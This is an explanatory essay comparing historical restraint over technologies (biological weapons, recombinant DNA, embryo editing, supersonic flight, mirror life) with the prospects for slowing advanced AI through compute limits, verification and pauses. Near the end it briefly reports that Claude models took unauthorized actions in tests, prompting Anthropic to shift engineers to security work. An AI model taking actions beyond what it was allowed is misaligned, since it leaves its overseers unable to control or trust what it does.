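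Some Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons until December 1991, when he toured several of their former weapons sites and found no sign of them. He defected in 1992, so he had reason to present himself as someone misled by his superiors. If his account is right, the lack of inspections let Soviet officials cheat without much fear of exposure and left American officials with no good way to prove that they weren't cheating too.

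Inspections might still have missed the Soviet programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts had an innocent explanation for everything. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any arms control treaty grants, yet they needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. Iraq had bought tonnes of bacterial growth medium, much more than its hospitals could have used, and this purchase helped to expose the production.

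Nuclear weapons are easier to check for than biological weapons. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, which normally come from large facilities, and inspectors can measure how much a country has. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a stockpile in weeks, so inspectors have no comparable quantity to measure.

### Biological weapons in 2026

Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Bush administration rejected it in 2001. A working group whose agenda includes compliance and verification is now preparing recommendations for a review conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and governments still disagreed sharply about controls on sharing biological materials and technology.

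The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reminded the group in December that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He credited it with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but warned that advances in AI and biotechnology are making it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons. The US government has accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

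In this case, too, "humanity chose restraint" leaves out who made the choices. A fuller version would be that Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, nearly every government promised to do without such weapons, and Leonid Brezhnev's government made the same promise while secretly building more.

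## Civilian technologies that were stopped, delayed or restricted

Most weapons interest only governments, but civilian technologies also attract researchers who want to publish, companies that want to sell, and patients or passengers who want the benefits, so more people have to hold back. Some people have still done so, for periods ranging from seven months to more than fifty years.

### Recombinant DNA

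In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. A bacterium that takes it in copies it every time it divides, so researchers can make as much of it as they like.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was one of the first to make recombinant DNA. He was working with SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, warned him that laboratory workers might be at risk if DNA carrying tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that most laboratories used and that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

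Others went ahead. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and its president turned to Berg. In a letter to the journal *Science* in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

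- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

They asked scientists only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

"We" in this letter means the eleven people who signed it. They included Cohen and Boyer, who were as able as anyone to do the experiments they wanted everyone to put off. The signers conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that waiting would postpone, or possibly end, some worthwhile research.

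The eleven signers could not enforce the request. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause. The claim is hard to prove because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but it is plausible. Few groups could do the experiments yet, and they could expect the pause to be short because the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

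About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Most participants agreed to resume the research under strict rules, which ended the pause after seven months. In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations.

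The guidelines set two kinds of containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on exit. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At its middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

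The guidelines delayed some researchers. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the human gene for insulin, which required P4 containment, so they took the experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. A rival group working with a new company, Genentech, built the gene chemically instead, which counted as less dangerous under the guidelines. That group made human insulin first.

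Congress enacted none of the proposed legal controls on recombinant DNA research, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, did restrict it. NIH's National Library of Medicine overlooks this when it says that no control proposed by federal, state or local legislators became law. The Cambridge city council halted the riskier experiments in July 1976 and asked a panel of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, to study them. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules of its own. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained that scientists alone imposed and lifted the 1974 pause, whereas in Cambridge people who lived near the laboratories had a say.

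With experience, the strictest rules soon looked excessive. NIH relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978 and several times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. James Watson, one of the eleven signers, later regretted the letter. Berg thought the early caution may have helped the technology succeed, partly because it reassured the public. It is hard to say who was right, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted if the laboratories had carried on.

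### Heritable genome editing

In 2019, when he was 92, Berg signed another call for a pause, this time on heritable genome editing. This means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on.

A few months earlier, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025), he had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, on three embryos to try to make the children immune to HIV. Other scientists said the technology was too new to use in human reproduction. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China's legislature later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

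The existing rules and norms failed to stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies, though they may have discouraged others. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos so that deaf couples could have hearing children. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead. Nobody has publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited child outside He Jiankui's experiment.

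In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on heritable human genome editing prohibited it and none expressly allowed it. Grace (2022) writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it is valuable and would make them more competitive, and that they held back without explicit coordination. Some European countries did coordinate, through a 1997 convention. The competitive advantage is also doubtful, because edited children would take about twenty years to grow up and nobody knows how to edit an embryo to make a more productive adult.

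In the United States, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires the Food and Drug Administration's permission for a trial. Since December 2015, a condition in the agency's budget has barred it from considering applications for such trials. Congress has to renew the condition with each budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee restored it a few weeks later. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the ban might change because the Trump administration favoured deregulation and supported fertility treatment.

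In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the practice as far too risky for clinical use. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* says the call has no legal force and is meant to guide legislatures. Some members of these organisations sell treatments for existing patients and could lose business in a scandal over edited babies, but they also understand the technology well.

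*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives three reasons for waiting: there is little medical need, nobody has shown that editing is safe, and the ethical and governance questions remain open. The first reason matters most for judging how much is lost by waiting. Most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The couples who lose by waiting are mainly the few who can't produce a healthy embryo, for instance because both partners have cystic fibrosis.

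The safety problems also look real. Editing may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or make unintended changes that later generations inherit. In June 2026 ISCT, one of the three organisations, listed a news report on base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA. According to the report, the method had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others.

Several companies want to offer heritable editing anyway. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, a former wife of He Jiankui, was the first to announce such plans publicly. Her company, named after the Manhattan Project and soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed within months, as did a Californian company, Bootstrap Bio. The Center for Genetics and Society carried a report that cited money problems and internal conflict as causes. Tie called the end of Manhattan Genomics a "constructive conclusion"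 when she announced her next company, Origin Genomics.

Origin Genomics launched in March 2026 and says it will work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. By September it was testing its technology on cells in New York (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). A competitor, Preventive, has looked at working abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, *Build-A-Baby*). Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that editing the genome of a sick adult is difficult and usually can't reverse the damage the disease has done (Piquard 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). He is right about many diseases, but most families could prevent the same damage by testing embryos.

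Kleeman's (2026) profile of Tie has an inevitability claim as its headline, *‘There is no way to stop this’*. By the time it was published, two of the companies had stopped without any government forcing them to, and Congress was still preventing the American regulator from considering an application. A more accurate claim would be that nobody can be sure of stopping every clinic in every country, as He Jiankui had shown.

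### Supersonic airliners

In 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding the development of an American supersonic airliner. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

President Kennedy had announced the American programme in June 1963, just after the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde, which Britain and France were developing together. The US government agreed to pay most of the development costs. Boeing won the contract to build the aircraft, but its first design was too heavy and its engineers had to start again. By 1971 the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and Boeing hadn't finished a prototype.

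The opponents had different objections. William Shurcliff, a physicist, ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Conservation groups worried about noise and the upper atmosphere, and Senator William Proxmire thought the programme wasted public money. In March 1971 the House of Representatives narrowly voted to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The House voted to restore it in May, but Boeing said restarting the work would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate refused to go along.

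In 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner but didn't prohibit it. Boeing and the airlines could have paid for it themselves but didn't, which suggests they doubted it would make money. The decision is therefore a weak example of deliberate restraint.

The protests may still have decided the vote, since the programme would have survived in the Senate that day if three senators had voted the other way. But the cost or the noise could also have persuaded three senators.

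Noise is a much better explanation for the 1973 ban. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the FAA had military jets make eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for about six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to public opinion surveys like this one. The ban also made supersonic airliners less profitable, because airlines couldn't use the extra speed on overland routes such as New York to Los Angeles and so had fewer routes on which to recover the price of the aircraft.

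Britain and France continued without the Americans. Their 1962 treaty had no withdrawal clause, so when a new British government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, it feared France would take it to court. The American airlines Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, mainly because it would be expensive to run. The overland ban took effect three months later, but the airlines had known for years that it was likely, so noise may have influenced them too.

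Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976. Local opposition kept it out of New York's Kennedy Airport until late 1977. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they had 14 aircraft in service between them. The British and French governments never recovered what they spent developing it. The airlines retired it in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for only about seven months.

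Supporters of the American supersonic airliner programme had warned that other countries would build such aircraft if the United States didn't. Other countries did, but the United States lost little by staying out, because the foreign airliners were unprofitable.

President Trump began to reverse the overland ban in June 2025. His executive order gave the FAA 180 days to set an interim noise standard, according to PolicyRisk. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, about seven months late. The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the surface stays within 0.11 pounds per square foot (Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026)). Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot.

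Aircraft could meet this limit through an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above it, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft is flying only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic's XB-1 test aircraft has achieved this, according to CNN's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the FAA based its standard largely on collected data and manufacturers' statements, so part of the evidence comes from companies that want to sell these aircraft.

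The FAA's proposal would only partly reverse the ban. It would replace a limit on speed with a limit on noise, and noise was the reason for the ban. It does not cover noise at take-off and landing, as the AAAE's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule to Enable Supersonic Flight Over Land* points out. Aircraft that rely on Mach cutoff would also have to fly far more slowly over land than Concorde did over the sea. The American ban never applied over water, and the three-hour flights from New York to London that Maharishi mentions would be almost entirely over water. The 1973 ban stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule.

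### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms, which mirror each other like a left hand and a right hand. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, such as right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids in proteins. Mirror life would be made from the opposite forms. Nobody has built a mirror organism, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

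Some researchers wanted to build mirror organisms out of curiosity, and others hoped to use them to produce drugs. Mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body, and mirror bacteria could make them in large quantities. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, for research intended to design, build and safely use mirror cells (Congressional Research Service (2025)).

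Enthusiasm for creating mirror bacteria faded when synthetic biologists discussed it with scientists in other fields, as The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Mirror bacteria would struggle to digest much of the food in nature, but mirror versions of bacteria that live on substances with no left- or right-handed form, such as carbon dioxide, might avoid this problem.

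In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, and called for a moratorium on creating them. Some of the scientists had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

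A summary of the article *Biological risk from the mirror world* recommends that "humanity" avoid creating mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for the research. The advice to funders is much more useful, because hardly anyone has the skills to work on a mirror bacterium, and most of those who do depend on grants.

Several American funders have said they won't support work aimed at creating mirror life, and the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria. Governments have mostly gathered advice. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) contains the proceedings of a workshop requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an organisation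 connected with the scientists' warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger government action. Others have proposed a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, or legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the US government to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. An American mirror bacterium wouldn't protect anybody from a foreign one, and either could spread around the world, so the usual argument for racing a rival doesn't apply.

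Kalra and colleagues also want governments to act before anyone makes the first mirror organism, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection might help enforce a ban, but mirror bacteria that had already spread might still be impossible to contain.

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, and others have argued that a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature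 (*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Such a moratorium could hurt Zhu's research, but he may still be right that mirror organisms are far off.

A small survey of professionals who might conduct or regulate the research found similar uncertainty. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports that 27% of respondents supported prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

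Researchers would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria if they could still make mirror molecules for drugs. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists warning about mirror life, co-founded a company that works on such molecules, and he describes them as "very useful and not very dangerous". It is harder to decide which steps between the molecules and the bacteria to allow. A mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble a mirror cell's proteins, could make drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building the cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody built one, but says he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. A rule that allowed the ribosome but banned putting it into a cell would preserve more of the benefits than banning both, but would leave less warning if somebody broke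 it.

### Comparing the civilian cases

| Technology | Who decided | Instrument | Duration | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Eleven scientists, the Asilomar participants and NIH | A voluntary pause, then conditions on grants | Seven months, then stricter rules for a few years | The research resumed and became routine |
| Heritable genome editing | National governments; in the United States, Congress | Bans and, in the United States, a condition on a regulator's budget | In the United States, since 2015 | One known breach, and companies preparing to try |
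| An American supersonic airliner | Congress | Ending a subsidy | Since 1971 | Others built supersonic airliners, which lost money |
| Supersonic flight over US land | The FAA | A regulation | Since 1973 | The FAA proposes a noise limit instead |
| Mirror life | Researchers and funders | A public warning and refusals to fund | Since December 2024 | Nobody is known to be building it |

People gave up the least by forgoing a technology when they could get most of its benefits another way. Couples can have their embryos tested instead of edited, chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and passengers can take a slower aeroplane instead of a supersonic one. Biologists had no good substitute for recombinant DNA, and their pause was the shortest. They might not have kept to a ten-year moratorium, especially once companies saw they could sell human insulin.

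Many of the people who might have gone ahead also relied on a few sources of money, which made them easier to stop. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, and Congress ended the American airliner by refusing to pay for it. The embryo-editing companies are harder to restrain this way because if one private investor refuses, another may agree. So far, though, two of them have failed partly for lack of money.

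The 1974 pause was meant only as a delay, and the scientists used it to work out safety rules. The proposed moratorium on heritable editing is also a delay, but ten years won't settle whether editing is safe unless somebody does the research in the meantime. The FAA set no end date for its overland ban, which has lasted 53 years. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued in 2016 that by banning speed instead of noise, the agency had removed much of the reason to develop quieter supersonic aircraft. This is a fair criticism of the rule, although a noise limit in 1973 would also have kept Concorde from flying supersonically over land.

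Critics can point to much worse harm from caution in medicine. Grace, who favours considering restraint on AI, lists research on vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes throat infections and rheumatic heart disease. She says the Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Not all those deaths can be blamed on the ban, because nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a working vaccine. But even if they had only a small chance of success, stopping them for decades did far more expected harm than the seven-month pause on recombinant DNA.

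## How far the record of restraint carries over to AI

A few cases can't show how often people hold back from a technology, because whoever picks the cases can make restraint look common or rare. In 2022 two researchers interested in AI, Katja Grace and Matthijs Maas, each published a longer list of cases.

### Two collections of cases

Grace looked for valuable technologies that people seemed to be researching or adopting drastically more slowly than they could, because they worried about safety or ethics. Most of the roughly ten entries on her list are whole fields, such as nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and medical research. She presents the entries as guesses, and isn't sure that weapons belong, since some may not be useful.

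She also describes an unintended delay in developing penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought". Penicillin supports only the claim about economic forces, because nobody chose to withhold it.

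Maas compiled about 160 candidate cases of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Some look like deliberate restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, all gave up plans for "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Others don't, such as mechanised sawmills, which hardly anyone in England pursued for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

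Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from states' rational interests, and often better than people expected at the time. He doesn't infer that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

### Errors in both directions

Lists like these leave out some cases of restraint. The only record of a weapon that officials considered and dropped may be a memo in a closed archive, and Maas could include only cases with public records. Some decisions leave no record at all, as when a biologist thinks of a dangerous experiment and tells nobody.

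The lists also include technologies that people gave up for other reasons. Maas says electric cars once matched petrol cars' share of the American market but declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Batteries are a likelier explanation. Early ones stored so little energy that the cars couldn't go far, and engineers took most of a century to improve them enough. Companies might have spent more on batteries if buyers had cared more about exhaust fumes, but even then nobody decided to hold back the electric car, since its decline would have come from what buyers preferred.

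Project West Ford, a US plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit and bounce radio signals off them, is another doubtful case. Maas lists it as abandoned, but the US military put the needles into orbit in 1963 and they worked, though communications satellites soon did the job better. Grace's list has a similar problem with fracking. Some governments have banned it, but American companies used it to make the United States the world's largest oil producer.

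The doubtful cases are still useful against the claim that inventions always arrive as soon as they are possible. English investors, for example, may have ignored sawmills for centuries by mistake. But such a mistake is poor evidence that a government could stop an invention on purpose.

### Why a list of successes gives no rate

Neither Grace nor Maas counted how many technologies people seriously tried to restrain, so their lists don't show how often restraint succeeds. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were real successes, the success rate would be 80% if people had tried to restrain 200 technologies, 10% if they had tried with 1,600, and 1% if they had tried with 16,000.

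The number of successes is also uncertain, because nobody knows what fraction of Maas's candidates were failures or bad investments, or what fraction of the real cases left no public record. If half of the candidates were failures or bad investments, 80 would remain. If those 80 were only a quarter of the real cases, the true number would be 320.

A proper count of attempts at restraint would include failures such as the Hague Declaration of 1899, in which governments promised not to use shells to spread poison gas. Both sides in the First World War fired such shells in enormous numbers.

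Nuclear weapons come closest to being a case where the number of attempts is known. About three-quarters of the governments that undertook or considered a weapons programme have no bomb. But the others were enough to bring the bomb into existence, and a rate of restraint that limits a technology's spread can still be too low to prevent its invention. If each of eight AI developers independently had a three-in-four chance of holding back, the chance that all eight would do so would be only 10%.

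### AI beside the earlier technologies

Without a general rate, the best guide is whether AI has the features that made restraint easier in other cases.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could build it | Dozens of governments | Most governments and some smaller groups | Nobody yet, and few laboratories could try | A few leading companies, with others months behind |
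| Cost | A national industry | Low | Research grants | Billions of dollars a year for the leaders |
| Visibility | Inspectors can measure the fuel | Very low | Low, but there are few specialists to watch | Data centres are easy to see, but what they compute is not |
| Value to the builder | Military | Military, but doubtful | Small if chemists can make mirror molecules | Commercial and military, long before the final product |
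| Ease of copying | Hard without the fuel | Easy from a sample | Easy from a living sample | Easy for a finished model, hard for the chips |
| Agreement about the danger | Wide | Wide | Wide among the specialists, with some dissent | Disputed |

Like a nuclear programme, AI needs scarce equipment from large facilities, but a finished model is as easy to copy as a bacterium. AI also has far greater commercial value than any of the other three.

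### The case that AI is harder to restrain

Maas suggests that people found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it would take a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profit along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or if the public disliked the technology. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI. The public has since become warier, but the point about profit is even stronger now. A mirror bacterium earns nothing until somebody makes one, whereas customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars a quarter for models that are steps towards more capable ones.

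Each advance in AI also takes less computing than outsiders thought. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and public estimates of the computing used to train them had typically been too high.

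Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can realistically perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so about 29,000 of them could finish the run in 100 days. The estimate assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments probably cost a frontier developer much more, but many companies and governments could afford the run itself.

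The price of matching a given model also keeps falling, because researchers find algorithms that need less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $23 million in a year and $4 million in two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a lower rate of about threefold a year, but that rate comes from the price of running open-weight models, not the price of training them. If training costs fell threefold a year, the same run would still cost about $16 million after two years.

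This is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to be dangerous, or already are. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have needed more computing. Nesov's figures are guesses, but he is right that what matters is how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. Even if he is right about today's models, the computing needed for the same capabilities would eventually fall enough for smaller clusters to supply it.

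People who can't train a model may be able to copy one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

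Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a somewhat longer lag for skills useful in cyberattacks. All these figures may understate the top companies' lead because, as Raschka notes, those companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of general use would have to act within months of its first appearance or prevent other developers from publishing their weights.

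The lag is weaker evidence about what would happen if the leaders stopped. Raschka measured how quickly other developers match a level that somebody has already reached. They may be slower when nobody has shown them what works, so a developer three months behind could need much longer than three months to take the lead.

Restraint is also hard to check. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warns that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, and says Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

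Measuring what models can do is a difficult alternative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore make a model more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss.

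Companies that want to slow down admit in a joint letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

### The case that AI is easier to restrain

Someone who copies a model's weights gets that model, but needs chips to build a better one. Chips can't be copied the way weights can, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although he thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

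These two views are compatible because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Most ideas fail, and the only way to learn which ones work is to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive. If the company's compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. So a cap on research compute would cancel much, though not all, of the gain from automated researchers.

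The evaluation organisation METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company with more productive researchers has a reason to buy them more compute. The exponents are assumptions, but he says his main result doesn't depend on them.

Falling costs may also help small groups less than the averages suggest. Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they save little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25.

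The real differences may be larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient over ten years. For a run of 10^16 operations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same period. This makes a hobbyist less likely to build a frontier model. It is less reassuring about a company that can afford 10^25 operations, since a run of that size is still very large.

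Restraint would also leave AI companies with products to sell. People gave up civilian technologies most readily when they could get most of the benefits another way, and today's models already provide many of the benefits people want from AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests moving computing power from research to serving customers. In its example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

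Auditors would check the company's logs to see where its compute went. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That estimate is for a design, so the actual error could be very different once companies had a reason to cheat.

Some developers have already held back briefly. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If his account is right, the delay is deliberate restraint, since Anthropic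 could have gone on and had strong commercial reasons to do so.

It is also very short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His comparison implies that a company could wait six weeks and probably keep its place, but could lose the lead if it waited a year. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its models took unauthorised actions in tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described pauses and slower releases at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but said "neither is stopping."

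A longer delay would need rivals, including Chinese ones, to join in. Grace thinks Americans give up on this too easily, partly because of the way they use "we". People who say "if we slow down, China will win" are usually planning on behalf of the United States. But if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Someone who can't persuade the US government might be able to help persuade the Chinese government instead.

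The two cases partly concern different periods. Scarce chips and a small number of leading companies make a delay possible now, but better algorithms and published weights make it harder to sustain. So AI looks easier to delay for a year or two than biological weapons, but harder to give up for fifty years than a supersonic airliner.

### How dangerous the builders think it is

Whether anyone has to enforce restraint depends on what the builders believe. Grace illustrates this with a game between two sides. A side loses one unit by building, and takes ten units from the other if it builds alone. But if either side builds, there is some probability, p, of a disaster in which both sides lose ten units instead.

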